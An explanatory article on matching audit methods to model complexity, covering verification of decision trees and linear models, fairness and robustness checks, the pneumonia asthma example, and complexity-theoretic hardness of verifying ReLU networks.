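# Matching audit methods to the complexity of the model being audited

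## What does it mean to audit a model, and what makes one model more complex than another?

An audit of a machine-learning model is a structured check of whether the model meets stated claims, rules or standards. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A bank, for example, might train one on records of past loans and use it to approve or refuse new applicants. How thorough the audit can be depends heavily on the kind of model. For a small decision tree, a computer can go through every possible case and prove what the answer will be. Most such proofs are infeasible for a large neural network, so auditors rely instead on partial proofs, samples, explanations, study of the internals and tests of behaviour. Matching the audit to the model requires knowing which methods work on each kind of model, what they guarantee and what resources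 they require.

### Audits, properties and proofs

Some people use the word "audit" more broadly than others. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), uses it to mean probing a system from the outside, usually without its owner's cooperation, to infer how it works. Metaxa's early example is SABRE, the booking software that American Airlines developed for travel agents in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and gathered data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it termed "display bias".

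*Auditing large language models* (2023) defines an audit broadly as any systematic and independent gathering and weighing of evidence about an entity, which may be a model, a process or a whole organisation. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) quotes a 2026 MIT Press book, co-written by Metaxa, that defines an audit as a rigorous evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. The book's definition is the most useful for comparing models because it covers both a mathematical proof about a scorecard and a week spent probing a chatbot.

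An audit needs a property to check, meaning an exact statement about the model's behaviour, such as "raising income never turns an approval into a refusal". A counterexample is an input for which the property fails. Here, it would be a pair of applicants who differ only in income, where only the one with the higher income is refused. Verification is proof by computation that the model has the property for every input in a stated set, so a proof for incomes up to 200,000 does not cover an applicant who earns 250,000.

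Some properties concern whole populations. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use a ratio instead, requiring the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the advantaged group's to reach a threshold, commonly 0.8. No single applicant can show that a model fails this requirement, and whether it passes depends on which population the auditor assumes. Other properties are hard to state exactly. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should be truthful and fair, but as *Auditing large language models* points out, such notions are hard to define in measurable terms.

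The vocabulary is unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses "verification" for confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used for training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reserves "verification" for proof and uses "auditing" for the search for violations. An audit in the ordinary sense can involve either looking for violations or ruling them out, and the difference between these two tasks is what separates easy models from hard ones.

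### The model and its surroundings

A model is usually part of a larger system. The bank's model works alongside an application form, a fraud filter and staff who can override a refusal, and the organisation running that system decides when to retrain the model and who answers complaints. *Auditing large language models* therefore proposes separate audits of governance, the model and the applications that other firms build on it.

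A clean result on one of these does not carry over to the others. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", meaning conclusions about a whole company drawn from a test of one component. Conversely, an audit of the surrounding system can establish whether a company would detect and contain a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The model's complexity mostly affects the audit of the model itself. An inspection of who at the bank signs off on changes would probably look much the same for a scorecard as for a neural network.

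### From scorecards to agents

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A scorecard is a linear model with small whole-number weights, so a clerk can calculate the score on paper. For example, a lender might add two points for a steady job, subtract three for a missed payment and approve applicants who score four or more.

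A decision tree is a sequence of simple tests, such as whether a person's income is above 30,000 and, if so, whether the person missed a payment in the past year. Each answer leads down one branch until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree with fifty leaves has only fifty routes to a decision.

Tree ensembles combine many trees, often hundreds. In a random forest, the trees vote. In boosted trees, training adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of those before it, and the model sums their outputs. Any one tree may be readable, but the decision depends on the combination of leaves that an input reaches across all the trees, and the number of possible combinations can be enormous.

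A neural network passes numbers through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without the nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear model. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network applies a different linear formula for each pattern of on and off units.

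Language models are neural networks, some with many billions of weights, that take in text and produce a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Repeating this step produces whole answers. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Ordinary software carries out the searches or commands in the model's output and feeds the results back as new input. An agent's behavior therefore depends on files, web pages and other programs as well as on its weights.

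### Four meanings of "complex"

Models along that range grow more complex in the everyday sense. But complexity can mean at least four different things, and a model that is more complex in one sense is not always more complex in another.

The simplest sense of complexity is size, meaning the number of weights in a network or leaves in a tree. Another is capacity, which is how well a model class can fit arbitrary labels, including random ones, and which statisticians have formal ways to measure. A model class is all the models of one kind that training could have produced, such as all trees of depth at most 8. A network from a class with huge capacity may still compute a very simple rule, so high capacity does not prove that a particular trained model is complicated.

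How hard a model is for a person to read is more difficult to define, because it depends on the reader. Vidal and Ferry describe simplicity as a widely used proxy, since models with few features and few interactions are generally easier to inspect. Simplicity is a better proxy than model class, because even a decision tree can have five thousand leaves, which is too many for anyone to read.

The remaining measure is computing time, meaning how long a computer needs to answer questions about the model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) formalized this measure in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first class of models. They studied questions about single decisions, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024)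 extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic.

Complexity classes sort problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example in which four hundred students want a hundred dormitory places, and the dean has a list of pairs who must not both get in.

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as whether a given list of a hundred students includes a forbidden pair.
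- NP contains the questions for which a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies the evidence, such as whether any acceptable list exists.
- coNP contains the questions for which a "no" is quick to check, such as whether every possible list includes a forbidden pair: a single acceptable list refutes it.
- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting questions, such as how many acceptable lists there are.

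The number of ways to pick a hundred students from four hundred has 97 digits, which is far too many to try one by one. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete" for it. Researchers strongly believe, but have not proved, that no fast general method exists for the complete problems of NP, coNP or #P. Verifying that a property holds for every input is typically a coNP problem. A single counterexample refutes the property, but there may be no comparably short evidence to confirm it.

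These classes describe the worst case, and problems are often easier in practice. Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for mixed-integer programs, a common way to write such problems down, have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware. Problems that were out of reach a few decades ago now take seconds or minutes. The label "NP-complete" describes how badly computing time can grow, but a particular model may still be easy to audit.

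Judged by computing time, neither linear models nor decision trees are simpler in general, because the result depends on the question. Suppose the bank's model uses only yes-or-no features and has refused a loan. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever the other features are. Checking whether a sufficient reason exists with at most a given number of features is quick for a linear model but NP-complete for a decision tree, as Barceló and colleagues proved. Counting how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to approval, once a few are fixed, is quick for the tree but #P-complete for the linear model, at least when the weights run to many digits. The NP-completeness result doesn't make a ten-leaf tree hard to read. Barceló and colleagues say they do not offer computing time as the definitive notion of interpretability, since most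 definitions of interpretability refer to people.

### How strong a result can be

In the bank example, an auditor checking whether more income ever hurts an applicant could get any of four kinds of result.

The strongest audit result is either a proof that a property holds for all inputs or a counterexample. This requires a method that is both sound and complete. Boetius and colleagues call a method sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it always produces one or the other in finite time. A complete method can still take too long to be practical.

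A sound bound is weaker but takes less computation. The auditor expresses the property as the condition that some number g, computed from the model's output, is zero or more. Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding technique, starts with the range of allowed inputs and bounds the result of each operation in turn, ending with guaranteed lower and upper limits on g. A lower limit of zero or more proves the property. An upper limit below zero means that every input in the range violates it. If the limits straddle zero, the result is inconclusive.

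That happens often, because the technique treats each operation separately. For example, if g = x − x + 0.5 and x is between 0 and 1, g is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic lets the two x's vary independently and gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. Splitting the input range in half gives a range from 0 to 1 for each half, which is narrow enough to settle the question. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, can turn an incomplete method into a complete one, but it takes more computing time. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same trade-off, contrasting verifiers that need heavy computation to find exact bounds with others whose bounds are valid but looser.

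A statistical estimate comes from a random sample. If an auditor draws 1,000 cases at random from the population the model will serve and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than about 0.3 percent of cases. This method works for models of any size, but it can miss rare failures, and it becomes less reliable the more the sample differs from the people who actually apply. Boetius and colleagues prefer guaranteed bounds to confidence intervals where the stakes are high, which seems right whenever those bounds are practical to compute.

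The weakest result is a failed search, in which the auditor looks for a counterexample, for instance by nudging inputs in whatever direction brings the model closer to a violation, and finds none. Vidal and Ferry stress that this is not proof, and that such searches can make a model look better than it is when the space of inputs is hard to search. A failed search also has no error rate, because the auditor did not choose the inputs at random. But if a search does find a counterexample that anyone can rerun, the result is conclusive, however the auditor found it.

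### What the auditor may see

The auditor's access limits which of these results is possible. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and works regardless of the system's internals. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and fuller access to also being able to inspect every component. The number of possible inputs can make it impractical to test them all with black-box access. Forty yes-or-no features allow about a trillion combinations, which would take about 35 years to test at a thousand queries a second.

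Sometimes the auditor gets explanations along with the outputs, such as the features that counted most towards a refusal, or the smallest change that would have reversed it. These can help the auditor decide where to look, but Vidal and Ferry caution that they can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for a related, intermediate level of access, where the auditor sees some internal quantities, such as the probabilities behind a language model's choice of words.

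White-box access means the auditor can read the model's full structure and parameters. Exact verification generally requires this access, because a proof about every input needs the formula that produces the outputs. For neural networks, Casper and colleagues write that white-box access also allows stronger searches for failures, study of the internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out dormant abilities.

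Access to the training data and process, called "outside-the-box" access, is more a different kind of evidence than a higher level of access. Cen and colleagues note that the same data can produce a hiring model that discriminates and one that does not, so the data alone cannot show which one the employer has. The data can help explain where a fault came from. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of access into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It treats time as a separate limit and notes that some outside evaluators have had less than a week with a model before its release.

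Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough. Cen and colleagues think it is more than enough in many cases, while Casper and colleagues hold that it misses failures that typical tests do not trigger, and that a model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination despite biases in its underlying reasoning. Much of the answer depends on the question being asked, and just as much depends on the kind of model. An auditor can easily estimate approval rates for two groups from outputs, but will struggle to find a fault that only one odd input in a billion triggers. With white-box access to a fifty-leaf decision tree, an auditor can read off every route to a refusal in an afternoon. The same access to a large neural network reveals all of its weights, but getting an answer out of them is a computing problem that is often infeasible.

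## What can be checked in a single decision tree or a linear model?

Each path through a decision tree covers a set of inputs that is simple to describe, and an auditor can answer many questions exactly from a list of those sets. An auditor can check a linear model about as easily from its weights. Knowing what these checks miss is harder, because a model can pass all of them and still do harm.

### A tree as a list of boxes

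Suppose a lender's tree first tests whether an applicant's income is at most 30 (in thousands). If it is, the tree approves when debt is at most 20. Otherwise, it approves when debt is at most 45. Every applicant reaches one of four leaves:

| Leaf | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 30 | at most 20 | approve |
| B | at most 30 | above 20 | refuse |
| C | above 30 | at most 45 | approve |
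| D | above 30 | above 45 | refuse |

Each row describes a box, meaning a separate range for each feature. On a chart of income against debt, the four leaves would be four rectangles that cover the whole chart without overlapping. Potharst and Feelders (2002), in *Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints*, show that every leaf is a box if each test in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, as is usual. Each test splits a box along one feature into two smaller boxes. Nobody can draw a box with fifty features, but a computer can store it as fifty pairs of numbers.

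An auditor can use the list to answer many audit questions by comparing ranges. If the lender states that nobody with debt above 60 gets a loan, the auditor only has to check the approving leaves, A and C. Neither extends past a debt of 45, so the statement is true for every possible applicant. If either extended past 60, any point in that leaf with debt above 60 would be a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete, and it finishes quickly.

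### How far away the nearest different decision is

Robustness takes slightly more work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest change to an input that would alter a single tree's decision. They measure a change by the largest movement in any one feature, and all the features may move at once. The algorithm has three steps:

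1. Walk down the tree from the top and compute the box of every leaf.
2. For each leaf with a different decision, work out how far each feature would have to move to enter that leaf's box. If the box allows values above l and up to r, a feature with value x needs to move by 0 if it is already in the range, by x − r if it is too high, and by l − x if it is too low. The distance to the box is the largest of these movements.
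3. Take the smallest distance over all those leaves.

The tree approves an applicant with income 34 and debt 40 at leaf C. Reaching leaf B would require income to fall by 4, with debt already in range, so the distance is 4. Reaching leaf D would require debt to rise by just over 5, with no change in income, so the distance is 5. Leaf B is therefore the nearest refusal, and no change smaller than 4 can alter the decision, even if income and debt both move.

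The answer for a refused applicant can involve several features. Someone with income 25 and debt 50 is at leaf B. They could reach leaf A by paying off 30 of debt, or leaf C by earning a little over 5 more and owing 5 less. The move to leaf C counts as a change of about 5 rather than 10, because only the largest change in any one feature matters.

For a tree with n nodes and d features, the algorithm takes time proportional to n times d, written O(nd), since it computes up to d ranges for each leaf. That is roughly a million steps for 10,000 nodes and 100 features. Chen and colleagues also give a version that takes O(n). Each test changes only one feature's range, so the program can carry the largest movement needed so far down the tree and update it at each test. At a leaf with a different decision, it compares that number with the best distance found so far. (The published pseudocode starts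 the best distance at zero, which must be a slip, because no later distance could then replace it. It should start at infinity.)

The result depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in hundreds and debt in thousands, the nearest refusal would be 40 units away in income and 5 in debt, so the decision would seem more sensitive to debt. Chen and colleagues rescale their data to run from 0 to 1. An auditor of a real lender would do better to choose a scale that reflects plausible errors, such as the typical gap between stated and true income.

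The same boxes show whether a single feature could change a given decision. The auditor lets that feature take any value, holds the others fixed, and looks for a leaf with a different decision. For an applicant with debt of 10, income makes no difference because A and C both lead to approval.

### Monotonicity, forbidden features and approval rates

An auditor may want proof that more income or less debt never turns an approval into a refusal. Potharst and Feelders check a decision tree for this by comparing pairs of leaves, because comparing every pair of applicants is impossible when incomes can take any value. For each refusing leaf and each approving leaf, the auditor compares the best-placed applicant who could fall in the refusing leaf with the worst-placed one who could fall in the approving leaf. If the refused applicant is at least as well placed on every feature, the tree fails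 the check.

The loan tree has four such pairs. Applicants in B always have more debt than those in A, and applicants in D always have more debt than those in A or C. The refused applicants in B always have less income than the approved applicants in C. Every refused applicant therefore has more debt or less income than every approved one, so the property holds for everyone.

Suppose training had set the debt limit for higher earners at 15 rather than 45. Someone with income 28 and debt 18 would get a loan, but the same person with income 34 would not. Comparing A with D would reveal this. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of leaves, but even a tree with 5,000 leaves has at most 6.25 million pairs with opposite decisions, which a computer can check in seconds.

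This check is worth running even when the training data fully respect the property. Potharst and Feelders report that CART and C4.5, two standard programs for growing trees, generally still produce trees that violate it. One remedy they describe is to grow many trees from resampled data and keep one that passes the check.

Checking for a forbidden feature is even easier. If no test in the tree uses sex, changing an applicant's recorded sex cannot change the decision. If a test does use it, the feature may still have no effect, since both branches could lead to the same answers. A feature affects some decisions exactly when two leaves with different decisions have boxes that overlap on every other feature. In the loan tree, B and C overlap for debts above 20 and up to 45, so income matters only for applicants with those debts.

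Calculating approval rates by group requires data about the applicants as well as the tree. Suppose 20 percent of male applicants fall in box A and 50 percent in box C, compared with 25 and 30 percent of female applicants. The tree then approves 70 percent of men and 55 percent of women. The demographic parity gap is 15 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.79, just under the common threshold of 0.8, even though the tree does not use sex as an input.

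The arithmetic is exact, but the percentages are only as accurate as their source. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) points out that a dataset may not represent the population, and proposes using a probabilistic model of the population, which a government agency might publish from census data. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) tests FairSquare, a tool that uses this approach. FairSquare solved 32 of 39 problems, proving 21 programs fair and 11 unfair. None of the decision trees tested used sex as an input, but FairSquare found several unfair when the population model included correlations between features.

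Those proofs were not always quick. FairSquare finished its analysis of one tree in under two seconds when the population model treated the features as independent, but it returned no result for another after 900 seconds with a correlated population. The difficulty is measuring how much of a complicated population falls in each box. With a plain list of past applicants, the auditor can run the tree on everyone and count, but the result covers only that list.

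### What the weights of a linear model settle

An auditor can check several of the same properties in a linear model by reading its weights. Suppose another lender computes a score of income minus half of debt, and approves applicants who score at least 10. Because the weight on income is positive and the weight on debt is negative, more income never hurts an applicant and more debt never helps. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on any decision.

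Checking the robustness of a linear model's decision takes one division. The applicant with income 34 and debt 40 scores 14, which is 4 above the threshold. If both features can change by up to e, the worst case is that income falls by e and debt rises by e, which lowers the score by 1.5e. The decision is safe for any e up to 4 / 1.5, or about 2.67. In general, the safe distance is the gap between the score and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

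Claims about whole ranges of inputs are just as easy to check. Among applicants with income of at least 40 and debt of at most 50, the lowest possible score is 40 − 25 = 15, so the model approves all of them. This method, called interval arithmetic, gives exact limits for a linear model because each feature enters the sum only once.

Readers can misread a linear model's weights when judging which features matter most, because a feature's effect on the score also depends on its range. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives an example in which a score depends on preparation time, with a weight of 1.5, and mood, with a weight of 5. Preparation time ranges from 0 to 50, so it can move the score by 75 points, three times as much as mood can, despite its smaller weight.

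Correlated features make a linear model's weights harder to interpret. Suppose a lender's data include both total income and salary, and the two are equal for every past applicant. A model that gives each a weight of 1 makes the same predictions for those applicants as one that gives income a weight of 3 and salary a weight of −1. An auditor reading the second model might conclude that it penalises people for earning a higher salary. Raising salary alone does lower the score, but for people like those in the data, a higher salary also means a higher total income, so the score goes up. The two models would score a new applicant who lives on rent from property quite differently, and the old data provide no basis for choosing between them.

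Even the sign of a weight can depend on which other features the developer included. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. This is presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine. A weight describes exactly how the model uses a feature when the others stay fixed, but it is much weaker evidence of the feature's effect in the world.

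### Conditions that do no work

The path to a tree's decision, which people often treat as the explanation, can mislead because it may include conditions that don't affect the outcome. In the loan tree, an applicant who reaches leaf D has income above 30 and debt above 45, and a refusal letter that copied the path would list both. But the tree refuses anyone with debt above 45, whatever their income. The income condition is also redundant at leaf A, where a debt of at most 20 is enough for approval, so two of the tree's four paths contain a redundant condition.

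Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some rules, any decision tree must have paths with redundant tests. One example is a rule that refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one at a time, so a person who has only the last sign is refused after ten tests. The path lists nine absent signs and one present sign, but the present sign alone explains the refusal. The same happens with any number of signs, so there is no limit to how many times longer a path can be than the real reason.

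The problem is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from algorithms designed to make trees as small and readable as possible, and found redundant conditions on 55 to 75 percent of the paths. One path tests five features when two are enough. In a tree they trained on a lending dataset, 73 percent of the 23 paths had redundant conditions, and on average about a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary.

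Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. That seems too strong, because their own paper includes a fast way to shorten a path's explanation. A program drops each feature on the path in turn. If the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with a different decision, the feature stays out; otherwise, the program puts it back. The remaining features form a sufficient reason from which none can be removed. This takes negligible time compared with training the tree, so an auditor or a lender has little excuse for reporting the raw path.

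The result may not be the only reason or the shortest one, which is NP-hard to find (no known algorithm is fast in every case). In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found an image of a handwritten digit for which a tree's decision had about 482 billion sufficient reasons, some very different from each other. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) conclude that some explanations take too much computation to be practical, even for models whose workings are fully open.

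Someone refused a loan often cares more about what would have to change for the loan to be approved, and that is easier to answer. Audemard and colleagues show that a computer can list every minimal set of features whose change would alter a tree's decision, in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

### Models too large to read

A person doesn't have to understand the tree to run any of these computations. Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path. A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves takes twelve tests per decision, so anyone can follow a single case. A computer could check all 4,096 leaves for monotonicity almost instantly, though nobody could keep them all in mind.

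Lipton therefore argues that neither trees nor linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or a linear model with very many features could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) also describes deep trees and linear models with hundreds of features as no longer very interpretable. It mentions shrinking them by pruning trees and by training linear models with LASSO, which pushes many of their weights to zero. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cap the depth of the trees in their benchmark so that a person can still trace the path to a decision.

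A model chosen for its readability can still have too many terms to check one by one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses a type of model that adds up one curve per feature, plus a small chart for some pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each effect separately. The version for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital had more than 4,000 of these terms. The paper examines three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than going through every term.

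### What no reading of the model shows

An auditor who read and understood every box would still miss some faults. Suppose that loan officers used to turn down sound applicants from one neighbourhood and the bank recorded them all as bad risks. A tree trained on those records would have boxes that look ordinary. If a tree tests postcode, the auditor can see exactly which postcodes lead to refusal, but needs a census to discover that most of the people living there belong to one ethnic group. The quantity the model predicts may also differ from the one its users care about, as happened with a set of models for pneumonia.

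In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, and Caruana and colleagues recount that one of them predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma.

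The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The models had correctly learned which patients died under the care they received. But the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without that care, and a model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk could have led doctors to send them home. Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

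The logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability, had learned the same pattern as a negative weight on asthma. The researchers could fix that by changing one number. They could also have retrained the neural networks without the asthma feature, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, even though on one dataset it scored 0.77 and the networks scored 0.86. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

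Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their own type of model on records of 14,199 patients from that project. The model had 56 terms, few enough to go through one by one, and the asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get more care and get it earlier, but they say this needs further investigation.

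The odd shape of the heart rate curve led to the discovery that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero. Other features of the curves remain unexplained. For example, predicted risk jumps at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, or might be an accident of training.

An auditor who already suspected a problem with asthma could have found the effect in a neural network too, by changing that one feature and watching the predicted risk. A readable model helps most with effects that nobody suspected, because an auditor can look through all of them. But someone still has to recognise that an effect is wrong, and experiments are needed to measure how reliably people do so. The asthma rule stood out because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for a pneumonia patient.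 An auditor could easily have mistaken a similar error in a less familiar feature for a real finding.

The repair also requires outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They also warn that retraining the model after adding or removing features can change the remaining curves because of correlations. Retraining without asthma could therefore shift part of its effect to a related feature such as wheezing. Doctors have to supply the amount by which asthma should raise the risk, because too few of the asthmatic patients went without intensive care for the records to show it.

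## Why is a neural network harder to check than a tree, even with full access?

An auditor who has all the weights of a neural network can compute its output for any single input, but doesn't have a list of cases like the leaves of a tree. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions, one for each pattern of on and off units that can occur, but there can be a great many of them. A hundred units in one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can divide the possible values of ten inputs into about 19 trillion regions.

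A linear model with forty yes-or-no features has a trillion possible inputs, but an auditor can still settle many questions about it with one pass over its weights. A large number of inputs therefore isn't enough to make a model hard to check. To show that networks are harder, someone has to show that no such shortcut exists. Barceló and colleagues did this by taking the same four questions and finding the complexity class of each question for each kind of model.

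### Four questions about one decision

Suppose a lender's model uses only yes-or-no features and has refused an applicant. The questions are whether changing at most k features would reverse the refusal, whether some set of at most k features is a sufficient reason for it, whether a given set is a sufficient reason, and, once a few features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval.

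| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a change to at most k features flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions lead to approval? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easy to answer for linear models because each feature moves the score by a fixed amount, whatever the others are. A program can find the smallest change by sorting the features by how far flipping each one would push the score towards the threshold, then flipping them from the top of the list until the decision changes. It can find the smallest sufficient reason from the same list by fixing features at their current values, starting from the top, until no values of the rest could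 change the decision.

To check a proposed set of features in a tree, an auditor only has to go through the leaves and confirm that the set rules out every leaf that leads to approval. Finding the smallest such set is harder because the features interact. One feature may rule out many leaves, and the best feature to add depends on which others are already in the set.

The order reverses for counting, which is easier on a tree than on a linear model. A tree's leaves never overlap, so a program can count the completions that reach each approving leaf and add up the counts. For a linear model, the program must count the selections from a list of numbers whose sum stays within a limit, which is #P-complete.

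Two shortcuts make counting feasible for linear models, even though the problem is #P-complete. If the weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard, a program can tabulate how many input combinations produce each total. Even if the weights have many digits, a fast algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, neither shortcut works for neural networks in general.

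Networks are never the easiest model in the table to check, and on three of the four questions they are harder than both other kinds. Σ₂ᵖ is a level above NP, for problems that would be in NP if the computer could get answers to other NP problems in a single step. The smallest sufficient reason problem is at this level because there are too many candidate sets to try, and checking even one is coNP-complete.

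### A network can hold a puzzle

The reason for all this hardness is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the dean who must find a hundred compatible students among four hundred. Give the network one input per student, equal to 1 if the student gets a place and 0 otherwise, and let "total" be the sum of the inputs. One hidden layer is enough to compute

output = ReLU(total − 99) − ReLU(total − 100) − the sum of ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) over all forbidden pairs i, j.

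The first two terms together give 1 if at least a hundred students have places, and 0 if not. Each remaining term subtracts 1 when both members of a forbidden pair have places. The output is therefore 1 for an acceptable list and 0 or less for any other. If the network "approves" a list when the output reaches 1, then it approves at least one list exactly when the dean's problem has a solution, so checking one means checking the other.

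Someone who has this network's weights can work out what every unit does but still can't tell whether any input leads to approval. The proof by Barceló and colleagues is more general. A ReLU unit can act as a NOT gate by computing 1 − x, or as an AND gate by adding its n inputs and subtracting n − 1, so a program can quickly turn any logic circuit into a network that behaves identically.

A decision tree could compute the dean's function too, but it would probably need more leaves than any computer could store. This qualifies the table's comparison, because the table measures the work relative to the size of the model. Questions about a tree are easy to answer partly because whoever built the tree has already separated the cases.

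The example depends on yes-or-no inputs. If every student could have half a place, no pair would trigger a penalty and the total would be 200, so the network would approve a list that isn't a solution. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that also works with fractional inputs. It encodes puzzles made of conditions such as "A or B or not C", using four ReLU units for each condition. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, and the network's highest possible output is one third of the largest number of conditions that can hold at once.

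### More layers and more inputs

The hardness shown in the table appears in networks with only a few layers, so classes such as NP can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterized complexity, which describes how the running time depends on one chosen quantity, such as k. For a problem of size n = 1,000 and k = 10, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a million steps, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰.

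On this finer scale, depth does matter. Assuming an unproved but widely held conjecture and weights with few digits, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27, for any positive whole number t. The smallest case compares 6 layers with 36, so the theorem doesn't show that the task is easier with 6 layers than with 12.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, get a sharper result by also taking the number of inputs into account. They study the problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever above zero. The obvious method is to check every region, and a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units can have on the order of n to the power h × d regions. They prove that no method can do essentially better in general. The proof assumes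 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that puzzles built from three-part conditions take exponential time to solve. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Both the number of inputs and the number of layers therefore belong in the exponent. With a single hidden layer of a hundred units, a network with three inputs has at most 166,751 regions, and a laptop can check them all. With ten inputs, the maximum is the 19 trillion mentioned above. Froese and colleagues show that the question is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers can grow, so limiting the number of inputs is not enough on its own.

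### Worst cases and trained networks

These are all worst-case results. They show that there are networks no fast method can check, but a bank would not train a network to allocate dormitory places, and the networks it does train may be easier to check. The hard networks would be less worrying if their weights had to line up exactly, because a little random noise would then make them easy. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, behaves similarly. It is slow on contrived problems but fast once they are perturbed slightly.

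Soltanalian proves that noise does not make exact verification easy in the same way. The proof starts from puzzles in which either all the conditions can hold together or at most nine in ten can. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The proof then adds random noise to every weight of the matching network, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 for weights between −1 and 1. The gap in output between the two cases and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of conditions, but the noise's effect is smaller, so the gap almost always remains. With 200 conditions, the chance that noise changes the right answer is less than one in ten billion.

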